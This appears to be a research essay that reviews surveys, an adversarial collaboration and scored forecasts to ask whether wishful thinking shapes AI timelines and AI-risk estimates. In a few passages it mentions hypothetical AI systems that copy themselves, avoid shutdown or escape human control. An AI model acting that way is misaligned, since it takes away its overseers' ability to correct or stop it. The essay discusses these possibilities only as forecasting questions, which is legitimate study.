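AI Impacts suggested testing for wishful thinking in AI forecasts by checking whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts on 71 statements about what AI will do or be in ten years, such as "improves our health" or "destroys humanity". Each person rated 15 statements chosen at random.

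People rated whether the development would happen within the next ten years on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen". On another, they rated how negative or positive they would consider it if it had come true. They also rated how risky it was for them personally and how useful it would be. Brauner and colleagues converted every answer to a scale from −100% to +100%, with 0% as the midpoint. An expectation of 25% therefore means that people leaned slightly towards "will happen", not that they gave it a one-in-four chance.

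The researchers averaged each person's answers and compared people with one another. Experts who valued the developments more highly also expected more of them, with a correlation of .39 (95% confidence interval .23 to .54). Variation in how experts valued the developments was associated with about 15% of the variation in their expectations. Among the public the correlation was .04, not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two correlations is larger than chance would readily produce.

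They also averaged the answers to each statement and calculated the correlation across statements instead of people. Experts thought the statements they valued more were somewhat more likely, with a correlation of .27, compared with .05 for the public. With only 71 statements, the expert figure is barely significant, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) had already reported no link among the public. It analyses the same 1,100 people, so it does not confirm the result independently. Both papers have since been peer reviewed and published in journals, the first under the same title (2025) and the comparison with experts as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

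The 2024 analysis by Brauner and colleagues contains some newer evidence on age. People who were more open to new experiences expected slightly more of the developments, as did people who knew more about AI, but the analysis reports no such link with age, although participants were between 18 and 85. If the stronger version of the Maes–Garreau law were true, the oldest participants should have been the most likely to expect the technology within ten years. But few of the developments would have lengthened anyone's life, and older participants saw more risk and less benefit in AI, so they may have had little reason to hope for these developments.

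### Why the experts' correlation is hard to interpret

The public sample came from a commercial panel and roughly matched the German population. The expert sample was a convenience sample, made up of people the researchers could reach. They wrote to about 450 people, including their own academic contacts and people who had recently published papers, and asked them to forward the invitation. Of the 119 people whose answers they kept, 77 lived in Germany. Only 57 called themselves experts or recognised authorities, while 51 said they were well informed and 11 claimed only basic knowledge. The correlation of .39 may differ among AI researchers generally, or among people at the companies that build the most advanced systems.

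Selection could have made the link between wanting advanced AI and expecting it soon look weaker or stronger than it is. Suppose people go into AI research either because they want the technology badly or because they expect it soon. Researchers who doubt that it is coming soon must then want it badly, or they would have chosen another career. Wanting and expecting would therefore tend to be negatively correlated among researchers even if they were unrelated in the population, an effect statisticians call Berkson's paradox. This could have hidden part of a stronger link. But if the people most eager to answer the survey were those who both wanted AI and expected it soon, and those who did neither, the link would look stronger than it is.

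Even if the correlation of .39 were accurate, it would not show that wishes caused expectations, since the same evidence can lead an expert both to value medical AI and to expect it soon. Many of the statements also combine a forecast of what AI can do with a forecast of whether it will do good. Someone who rates "improves our health" as likely may expect better results from AI than her colleagues do, without expecting faster progress.

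The random choice of statements is also a problem, because an expert who happened to get 15 pleasant and plausible statements would have higher averages on both scales than one who got 15 unpleasant and far-fetched ones, even if the two agreed about everything. This could have contributed to the correlation among the experts, for whom valued statements also tended to be likely, but hardly to the correlation among the public. Comparing each answer with the average answer to that statement would remove the problem.

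The value question also measured how people would regard something if it happened, rather than how much they wanted it to happen. A researcher may consider self-driving cars a good thing without caring whether they arrive in 2030 or 2045, and desirability bias would not affect the forecast of someone with no strong wish.

### More liked, but less expected

A few individual statements concern advanced AI more directly. The table gives average answers on the scale from −100% to +100%.

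| "In 10 years, AI …" | Experts expect | Experts value | Public expects | Public values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more intelligent than humans | −6% | −4% | 18% | −22% |
| is ahead of humans in its abilities | 25% | 25% | 30% | −15% |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24% | −51% | 18% | −46% |
| destroys humanity | −76% | −81% | −20% | −43% |
| is misused by criminals | 91% | −92% | 68% | −66% |
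| improves our health | 69% | 56% | 20% | 24% |

Each expert figure is based on only about 25 answers, so gaps of 10 or 15 points mean little. But in the first row, the experts disliked the idea of smarter-than-human AI less than the public did, yet thought it less likely within ten years. This does not fit the simple idea that people who like advanced AI expect it sooner.

Values cannot explain the disagreement about losing control of AI either. Both groups disliked that prospect about equally, but their expectations were 42 points apart. Experts' expectations did not simply follow their wishes. Of the 71 developments, they liked criminal misuse least and considered it most likely.

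Across the whole list, the experts did expect more than the public (25% against 13%) and took a less negative view (−4% against −20%). *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) describes a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts in the United States, in which the experts were also more optimistic about AI's effects in nearly every area. For example, 73% of the experts but only 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. However, someone could be optimistic about AI's effect on jobs and still think human-level AI is 60 years away, so these answers don't show when people expect it to arrive.

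### Wanting advanced AI to be far off

Many people would prefer advanced AI to arrive late or never. A literary translator may fear for her livelihood, or feel that her skill would mean less if a machine had it too. Someone who thinks human-level AI could be dangerous may want decades to prepare. Desirability bias would lead such people to expect AI later than the evidence warrants, and enthusiasts to expect it sooner.

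A translator who puts the chance of human-level AI 20 points too low worsens her expected Brier score as much as an enthusiast who puts it 20 points too high. The correlation of .39 among the experts shows that those who valued AI more tended to expect more of it, but it does not show who was mistaken. The enthusiasts may have been too hopeful, the others may have been reluctant to believe in something they disliked, or both.

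Armstrong and Sotala's data are poorly suited to detecting the second error. In the early decades of computing, many people said human-level AI was impossible. Those claims gave no date, so they are not among the 95 timelines. According to *AI timeline predictions*, none of the timelines from before the 1990s was longer than 50 years. Later, fewer people called AI impossible and more said it was a century or two away. The dated predictions therefore include the early enthusiasts but leave out many of the early doubters, some of whom may also have been engaged in wishful thinking.

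Under a reversed Maes–Garreau law, people who dread AI would place it just after their own deaths. A 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 would say 51 years, and a 70-year-old would say 11. Waiting times would again fall with age, so the near-zero correlation that AI Impacts found counts against this pattern as much as against the original. Armstrong and Sotala's window extended five years past the expected death, so it also covered such predictions. But someone who dreads AI could say 200 years at any age, and half of the predictions in Armstrong's "everyone else" group put AI more than 75 years away. Nobody recorded what these predictors wanted, so their dates may reflect reluctance, ignorance or a more neutral view than that of people in the field.

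Dread can also make people expect something sooner. People sometimes brace for bad news by expecting it, and frightening possibilities hold their attention. The German survey gives this some support. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI expected more of the developments, with a correlation of .21. Among the experts the correlation was .14, which could be due to chance. In both groups, people who saw more benefit also expected more developments. Among the public, then, people who believed AI would have large effects, good or bad, were more likely to expect it, and whether they approved made almost no difference.

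That average could conceal opposite reactions. If some people dismiss a threat and others brace for the worst, the two reactions will cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero between value and expectation even though feelings have affected everyone's answer. A survey could look for this by asking how often people think about the threat, or by following the same people as the technology advances. When news of a breakthrough arrives, people who dismiss the threat should discount it, and people who are bracing for the worst should give it extra weight.

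Asking more precisely about people's wishes would also help. Someone worried about safety may want human-level AI eventually but not before 2060, and people can't express that by saying whether it would be "positive". In the German survey, such a person could have given the same answers about AI's value as someone who wanted it next year. Surveys could ask people for the year by which they think human-level AI is more likely than not, and separately for the year in which they would most like it to arrive, allowing "never" as an answer to both.

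## Accusations of wishful thinking in the dispute over AI risk

Estimates of the danger from advanced AI vary widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts two prominent researchers. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. At least one of them is badly wrong. Each camp explains why the other would want to believe what it does, usually without survey evidence of what the other side wants.

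### What each side thinks the other wants

*The AI Timelines Scam*, a 2019 blog post, accuses people who forecast AGI soon of serving their own interests. An entrepreneur who promises quick success tends to raise more money than a cautious one. The post's example is the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project won €1.3 billion, though many people considered it a failure by 2013.

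*The AI Timelines Scam* makes a similar complaint about people who fear AI. The argument is that if dangerous rivals are about to build AGI, "we" must build a safe version first and discuss plans in private. The post dismisses these fears as "scary stories" and objects that they imply "a moral claim to resources". It also describes an organisation that expects AGI within 20 years but keeps many of its reasons secret, on the grounds that publishing them would bring AGI closer.

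Other critics think the warnings give believers a mission as well as money. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), complains that talk of AGI "sounds way too millennialist" and that people who predict it soon seem insular and closed to criticism. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Washington Post* article about critics who thought claims of existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research".

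Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) collects some of the ruder descriptions of AI safety researchers, including "megalomaniacal" and "AI weenies". He also turns suspicion on the sceptics, comparing doubt about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism, looking for its root causes and suggesting ways to reduce it among AI researchers. An AI researcher might prefer to doubt the danger because accepting it could mean that her own work is harmful. One reader of *The AI Timelines Scam* suggested another motive, that many researchers regard distant dates as more respectable because they remember the "AI winters", when interest and funding collapsed after a period of hype.

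Readers also objected that the post's method could be used to find bias in anyone. One thought that an equally compelling essay could "prove" a bias towards distant dates, or towards either American political party. The author disagreed. Another reader said that most people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for non-profit organisations, so business optimism had little to do with them. Someone replied that non-profits and universities sell advice, and that a very dangerous technology is good for business.

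Six years later, one reader returned to admit having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. The enthusiasts of 2019 had a motive to say that people underrated AI, but they had been right, "whatever their incentives".

### Arguments and testimony

Showing that someone wants a conclusion to be true does not refute their argument for it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) includes two arguments extracted from podcast interviews. LeCun argues that people will have AI assistants that block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy argues that permanent control of a superhuman AI would require complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more, which nobody has achieved. LeCun's hopes do not affect whether an assistant can block manipulation, and engineers could test that without knowing who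 made the argument.

Motives influence which arguments people hear. Someone who wants a conclusion may publish the points in its favour and leave out the rest, so a reader can check every argument she meets and still miss the ones against it.

Most people cannot check the arguments, however, and have to rely on an expert's testimony. The weight of that testimony depends on how likely the expert would be to say the same thing if it were false. An organisation that keeps its reasons secret offers only testimony, so its motives are relevant in a way that LeCun's are not when he explains how a filter would work.

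Gaultier (2020), in *God and the Girl*, considers how a listener should treat testimony from someone who wants it to be true. Tom and Peter know the same facts about a student called Mary. Tom believes that Mary is in love with him, and wants her to be. Peter believes that she isn't, but has no wish for that to be true. Diane has no opinion of her own and has to bet on one of them. Gaultier thinks she should bet on Peter, because people are prone to wishful thinking and Tom's wish may have produced his belief, while Peter has no such wish that could have produced his.

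The same reasoning applies if Diane doesn't know what evidence either of them has. Gaultier uses it to argue that an agnostic who knows nothing else should side with atheists, because atheists who wish God existed are more common than believers who wish he didn't. He also applies it to hydroxychloroquine, a cheap drug that some people believed would work against Covid. Many people who thought it was useless would have been glad to be wrong, while few people who thought it worked would have been glad to learn that it didn't.

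### What a hopeful expert's word is worth

Invented numbers show how much difference a wish could make. Suppose a listener thinks human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving "soon", meaning by some agreed date, and asks an expert. Imagine 200 such questions, where the right answer is "soon" for 100 and "not soon" for the other 100.

A neutral expert says "soon" in 80 of the cases where it is true and 20 of those where it is false. She is right 80 of the 100 times she says it, so hearing it from her should raise the listener's belief to 80%. A hopeful expert says "soon" in 95 of the true cases but also in 60 of the false ones, so she is right 95 of the 155 times she says it, or 61%.

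The hopeful expert's "not soon", however, is stronger evidence than the neutral expert's. She says it 45 times, and AI is coming soon in only 5 of those cases, so the listener's belief that AI is coming soon should fall to 11%. The same words from the neutral expert would lower it only to 20%. The table also includes a reluctant expert, who would prefer AI to be far off and whose errors mirror those of the hopeful one.

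| Expert | Says "soon" when true | Says "soon" when false | Belief after "soon" | Belief after "not soon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Hopeful | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Reluctant | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

An expert's forecast counts for more when it goes against her hopes, because she had to overcome them to make it. If a biologist who has spent her career on laboratory kidneys tells the woman on dialysis that they will not reach hospitals within ten years, the woman should take this more seriously than the same opinion from a biologist who doesn't care whether they do. But hopeful experts don't often make unwelcome forecasts. Over all 200 questions, the hopeful expert is right 135 times and the neutral one 160 times, so the neutral expert is still the better one to ask.

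These numbers support Gaultier's advice to Diane. If a hopeful expert says "soon" and a neutral one says "not soon", and their mistakes are independent, the listener should put the chance that "soon" is right at 28%. Gaultier thinks Diane should still side with Peter if a second hopeful friend agrees with Tom, and the numbers support this too, because the chance is then 39%. With three hopeful experts against one neutral expert, it is about 50%. If the hopeful experts all rely on the same sources, it would take more than three of them to balance the neutral expert.

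Gaultier's rule is for a listener who knows nothing else about the people she is judging, but in practice the hopeful person is often better informed. Suppose a neutral journalist correctly tells "soon" from "not soon" 60% of the time. The journalist's "soon" should raise the listener's belief to 60%, slightly less than the 61% for the hopeful expert's. Knowledge can make up for a good deal of bias, which was also the difficulty with Tichy's technology panels.

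The rule also assumes that the wish has no connection with the truth. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga suggested that God might have given people a desire for him so that they would come to believe in him, in which case the desire would lead to a true belief. Gaultier replies that this holds only if God exists, and Diane doesn't know whether he does. AI developers are a harder case, because their wish for rapid progress probably does make it more likely, since it leads them to work for it and they have a great deal of money to spend.

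Whether a speaker's motive favors or opposes her forecast may be the hardest thing to establish. A safety researcher who says that human-level AI is coming soon may dread it, in which case her testimony is unwelcome to her and should raise a listener's belief to 89%. But she may also gain funding and importance if the danger is near. She then resembles the hopeful expert, and the listener's belief should be only 61%. Her statement is the same in both cases, so her critics and admirers can each pick the motive that suits them, and that choice is itself open to wishful thinking.

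### Guessing the wish from the forecast

Gaultier thinks that if Diane knows what Tom and Peter believe but not what they want, she has no reason to prefer Peter, because both are equally likely to have wanted the answers they gave. If she has evidence that people who give Tom's answer usually want it more than people who give Peter's want theirs, she can use it, but that evidence has to come from somewhere other than the two answers.

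Suppose a listener ignores this and infers each expert's wish from the forecast. She assumes that anyone who says "soon" is hopeful and anyone who says "not soon" is reluctant. When she then consults the neutral expert, the forecast should move her to 80% or 20%, but she moves only to 61% or 39% and so loses most of what the expert knows.

It is worse if the listener is suspicious of only one side. If she treats "soon" as a sign of hope but accepts "not soon" as neutral, her belief will rise to only 61% after the first answer but fall to 20% after the second. The neutral expert gives each answer half the time, so on average her belief falls from 50% to about 41%. She could have predicted this fall before the expert spoke, so it doesn't reflect anything the expert knows about AI.

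A forecast can still be evidence of what the forecaster hopes for. Suppose a listener knows that half of all experts are neutral and half are hopeful, but can't tell which are which. When an expert says "soon", the chance that she is hopeful rises from 50% to about 60%. The listener should raise the estimate to 69%, which already allows for the expert's possible hopes. A listener who then decides that this expert is "obviously" an enthusiast and lowers the figure again is counting the same suspicion twice.

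Stavrova (2019), in *Social Perception of Forecasters*, tested whether people guess wishes in this way. She told 296 students at a Dutch university about Paul, a legal expert who had forecast the result of a coming referendum on a surveillance law. Some read that he expected the law to take effect, and others that he expected voters to reject it. They learned nothing about his own opinion, yet they rated his support for the law at 5.8 on a nine-point scale if he expected it to take effect and 3.6 if he did not. The difference is very large (d = 1.30). Students also placed Paul further to the political right if he expected the law to take effect.

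In a second experiment, 198 people judged 28 forecasters, who had predicted such things as rain tomorrow or a cure for cancer. The average effect was smaller, with a d of 0.52. People inferred wishes most readily when some people want the outcome and others do not, as with an election result, and hardly at all when nearly everybody wants the same thing. If this holds for AI, people should assume that someone who forecasts early human-level AI wants it, but not that someone who forecasts human extinction wants that. Few critics do claim that those who predict extinction are looking forward to it. They accuse them instead of wanting to be important, a wish that Stavrova did not ask about.

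The guesses had some basis, since they were strongest for the outcomes where the participants' own wishes and expectations were most closely linked. But for a few outcomes, such as a rise in income inequality, participants who wanted the outcome more thought it less likely, and they did not allow for this reversal when they judged other people. Even where the link is real, a person's expectations are a weak guide to their wishes. Among the German experts, the correlation between valuing and expecting AI developments was .39. If both follow a bell curve, about 63% of the experts with above-average expectations would also value the developments more than average.

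In her last experiment, Stavrova told 192 people that a man called Jack supported a political party and approved of its programme. They rated his desire for the party to win at 8.0 out of 9 if he thought its chances were very good, and at 7.2 if he thought they were very slim. They also thought he was less likely to vote for the party if he was pessimistic. So stating a wish openly does not fully protect a forecaster from suspicion. An engineer at an AI company who says that AGI is 40 years away may seem disloyal, and a safety researcher who says that the danger is small may seem to have changed sides. If they expect this reaction and keep quiet, public forecasts will match the speakers' interests more closely than their private beliefs do.

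### Eight weeks of argument

A more promising way to find out why people disagree is an adversarial collaboration, in which they do joint research using questions and tests that both sides accept. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 and published in 2024.

The institute recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with outstanding forecasting records, and the other two were experts on the subject. The concerned participants were all experts. The organisers found them through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls.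 The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The table gives the median answers to this and some related questions.

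| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first forecast) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| "Powerful AI" exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics barely changed their forecasts. The concerned group's median fell by 5 points, but not necessarily because of the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

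Rosenberg and colleagues first considered whether the groups had failed to understand each other. They think this is unlikely, because participants put in many hours and could summarise the other side's arguments well.

They then asked whether the two groups expected different things in the next few years. Participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5 on average.

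To illustrate a relatively informative crux, they describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and names an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.4%. The sceptic is responding to evidence, since one piece of news can more than triple the estimate, but would still be far from putting the risk at 20%.

The groups disagreed much more about the long run. Almost everyone expected "powerful AI", which the organisers defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking. But sceptics thought AI would take centuries longer to become the main force shaping the future, and would less often develop goals that threatened people. They also thought that killing everyone would remain difficult and that society would respond better to the danger. The two groups' forecasts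 were fairly close when the question covered a thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population.

These expectations rested on general assumptions about the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after people arrived, and concluded that a more intelligent newcomer is dangerous for everyone else. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of real systems behaving dangerously.

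Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether motives also played a part. They cite Kunda's work on motivated reasoning as one possible explanation for why extensive discussion changed participants' views so little, but they did not measure what participants hoped for. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether people they respected would change their minds by 2030. This could reflect a wish to belong, though the organisers think it more likely that participants would see peers changing their minds as a sign of surprising new evidence. A peer-reviewed account was published as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

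The project cannot show what divides AI experts in general, because it included only 22 people, who were chosen for their strong disagreement. The two groups also contained different kinds of people, so their opinions on AI were not the only difference between them. If superforecasters are more cautious about every unusual event, the gap may have less to do with AI than it seems.

### Those who want AGI sooner worry less

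Field asked experts when they wanted AGI, a question the adversarial collaboration did not ask. He defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. He emailed 1,090 people and 111 answered, about two-thirds of them academic researchers.

The answers formed two clusters. Some people saw AI as a tool that its makers can control. They tended to want AGI sooner and to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself, and wanted more caution. On a five-point scale of agreement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", people who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it built averaged 1.8.

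This correlation is what we would expect if people who want AGI persuade themselves that it is safe. But it is at least as plausible that their beliefs about safety shape what they want, since people who believe they can switch AI off have much less reason to delay it than people who believe they can't. Field asked about wishes and beliefs in the same survey, so the correlation cannot show which came first.

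Expectations of when AGI will arrive follow wishes less closely. Most of the safety researchers wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", yet they were the most inclined to think that existing methods could produce it, with an average agreement of 3.6 compared with 2.4 among academics and 2.3 in industry. They also disagreed most strongly that AGI was too far away to worry about. Wishful thinking would have led them to expect AGI later. They may have been preparing themselves for bad news or protecting the importance of their work, or they may have gone into AI safety because they already thought AGI was close. There were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

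Field emphasises that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that safety researchers should begin by explaining such concepts better. That may help, but people seldom study the vocabulary of a field they consider misguided, so unfamiliarity could as easily be a result of scepticism as a cause. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration learned the arguments thoroughly and remained sceptical, which is a reason to doubt that better explanations would reduce scepticism.

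### Hopes or background assumptions

Koçak, Puranam and Truong reached a conclusion similar to that of Rosenberg and colleagues using a very different method. They used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI between 2018 and 2026, and compared optimists about existential risk with pessimists. They traced each disagreement to its roots, the points that would still divide the speakers if they agreed on everything else. Of these roots, 40% concerned what causes what, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts, and only 11% values. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

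This does not rule out wishful thinking, in which a desire changes a forecast. If two people shared the same values and one had talked herself into a comfortable forecast, the analysis would classify their disagreement as one about forecasts. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, and they analysed public statements, which may differ from the reasoning that convinced the speakers.

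Both sides dread extinction, which makes the simplest accusation of wishful thinking less plausible, because a direct desirability bias should lower both sides' estimates. To explain the gap between 0.12% and 20%, an accuser has to suppose that one side's dread is much stronger, or that other wishes are involved, such as the wish for a quiet career or an important one. The charge that sceptics are protecting their work in AI fits the nine superforecasters badly, because they were generalists. They also gave powerful AI a 90% chance of existing by 2100, which would be an odd estimate from people who wanted to avoid thinking about it.

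However, nobody who gave 2450 as the date will live to see whether it was right, and the same is true of most forecasts for 2100. In the institute's earlier and larger tournament on existential risks, people with the strongest fears about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This fits the idea of verifiability constraints, that people show less restraint in forecasts that nobody can check. It also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable than it is today.

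There is therefore better evidence that the disagreement comes from differing background assumptions than that it comes from hopes. Participants in the collaboration could state their assumptions, and their forecasts followed from them fairly well, whereas the evidence about hopes consists of correlations that beliefs about safety could produce on their own. But nobody has compared the two explanations directly, and hopes may partly shape the assumptions. For example, a person who likes her life as it is may find it easy to believe that the world changes slowly.

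One way to tell wishful thinking from a general distrust of long arguments would be to look at subjects where the participants have nothing at stake. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to know whether sceptics about AI distrust arguments with many steps in other debates too. If they are just as wary of a long theoretical argument about, say, the origin of a language family, their doubts about AI probably reflect that general distrust. If they accept such arguments on every subject except AI, where the conclusion would be unwelcome, that would be some evidence for their opponents' suspicions. The same test would work on the concerned group, using equally long arguments with reassuring conclusions.

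## AI forecasts checked after their dates passed

In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the two sides disagreed mostly about the distant future, so neither will soon find out whether it was right. But researchers have been forecasting progress in AI since at least 1950, and the dates of many of those forecasts have passed. Checking them shows which way people erred, though not why. The people who checked them often also had a stake in the result.

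### A summer project and a book about 2009

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College the following summer trying to make machines use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged the proposal very wrong, because all the tasks were much harder than the organisers had believed.

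A defender could reply that the organisers promised an advance rather than a solution, and that almost any useful program would have been an advance. Nobody defined "significant" in 1955, so both readings are still possible.

The organisers wanted to build such machines, and they erred in the direction they hoped. But they also had good reasons for confidence. Some of them had built working computers or programming languages, and they were used to solving hard problems by starting with a simple model and improving it. Computers could already do mathematics that only very skilled people had done before, and nobody yet had much reason to think that ordinary English would be harder. Armstrong and colleagues think these reasons could have persuaded an impartial observer too, though they fault the organisers for expressing so little doubt.

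Critics of AI made mistakes too. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy and correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade. He also suggested that computers were approaching the limit of their abilities, decades before they beat the best human players at chess. Dreyfus later said he had never claimed that AI was impossible. Armstrong and colleagues ignore this and judge him by what he wrote in 1965, which is the fair way to treat enthusiasts and sceptics alike.

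The inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions that were easier to check. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided the description into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess as many as they could, in random order. To be generous about the date, they accepted any prediction that had come true by 2011.

The volunteers made 531 assessments. They called 27% of the predictions true and 32% false, and the other 40% or so were "weakly true", "weakly false" or impossible to classify. Kurzweil's success rate is 42% if "weakly true" counts as a success and 27% if it doesn't. One of his predictions was that people would harvest unused computing power over the internet to make virtual supercomputers with "human brain hardware capacity". One assessor might give him credit for the harvesting, while another might refuse because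 nobody agrees how much computing a brain does.

Kurzweil also commissioned investigations of his own record. One found 102 of 108 predictions correct (94%), and another found 127 of 147 correct (86%). The number of predictions differed between assessors because a paragraph about the future can count as one forecast or as five. Armstrong and colleagues treat commissioned gradings as self-gradings unless there is strong reason to think the assessor was independent.

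Kurzweil looked forward to people merging with machines, and his failed predictions mostly put developments too early, so his errors were also in the direction he hoped for. But he mainly extended existing trends, such as the steady growth in computing power, and someone who dreaded the future he predicted could have arrived at the same dates in the same way. Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% accuracy impressive for predictions that were often quite specific. They are more worried by the gap between that figure and Kurzweil's own estimate of his accuracy, which suggests that he was not learning much from his mistakes.

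### A survey about 2025

More recent forecasts often include numbers, so assessors have less to argue about. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people on what would happen by the end of the year. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

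| Question | Value when the survey began or soon after | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research tasks in machine learning (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
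| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters underestimated AI revenue and hacking skill, overestimated the software repairs, and were almost exactly right about mathematics and research tasks. If fear of AI had made them reluctant to expect progress, they should have underestimated it throughout. Part of the revenue error came from the question, which gave a starting figure several months out of date.

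Forecasts of public concern are the clearest case of an error in the direction forecasters probably hoped for. People who fear AI presumably want others to take the danger seriously, and they expected about three times as much concern as the polls later found. But Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a round number, such as 1% or 2%. People who discuss AI every day may also overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it, whatever they hope.

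Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risk from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for biological, chemical and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. OpenAI set the ratings itself, so respondents had to forecast the company's decisions as well as its technology. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

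Epoch AI, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the arrival of advanced AI, wrote the assessment. All three have an interest in showing that such forecasts are useful, though the table makes it easy for readers to judge for themselves.

### Superforecasters, company leaders and loud predictions

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who made up most of the sceptical side in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Developments they predicted in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

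The errors of company leaders and the public both look like wishful thinking. Leaders want fast progress and expected too much of it, while the public, which mostly takes a negative view of AI according to the German survey, expected too little. But large errors can also occur without a strong wish. The superforecasters had no obvious stake in AI and made some of the largest errors, which could have come just from assuming, as they did in the adversarial collaboration, that the world usually changes slowly.

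Todd also graded his own forecasts. In March 2025 he had argued there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks his figures for the end of 2026 were too low. That is easier for him to admit than figures that were too high, because it supports his case that people should take AI seriously.

Predictions by individuals turned out very differently. On the forum LessWrong, jessicata reviews a selection of them every year. Of the 11 predictions about 2025 that she graded, eight overestimated what AI would do. One person forecast a score of 75% on a difficult exam for AI systems called Humanity's Last Exam, but the best score was 37.2%. Another thought that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six months of improvement. The only clear underestimate was jessicata's own prediction that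 a word puzzle would remain too hard for AI.

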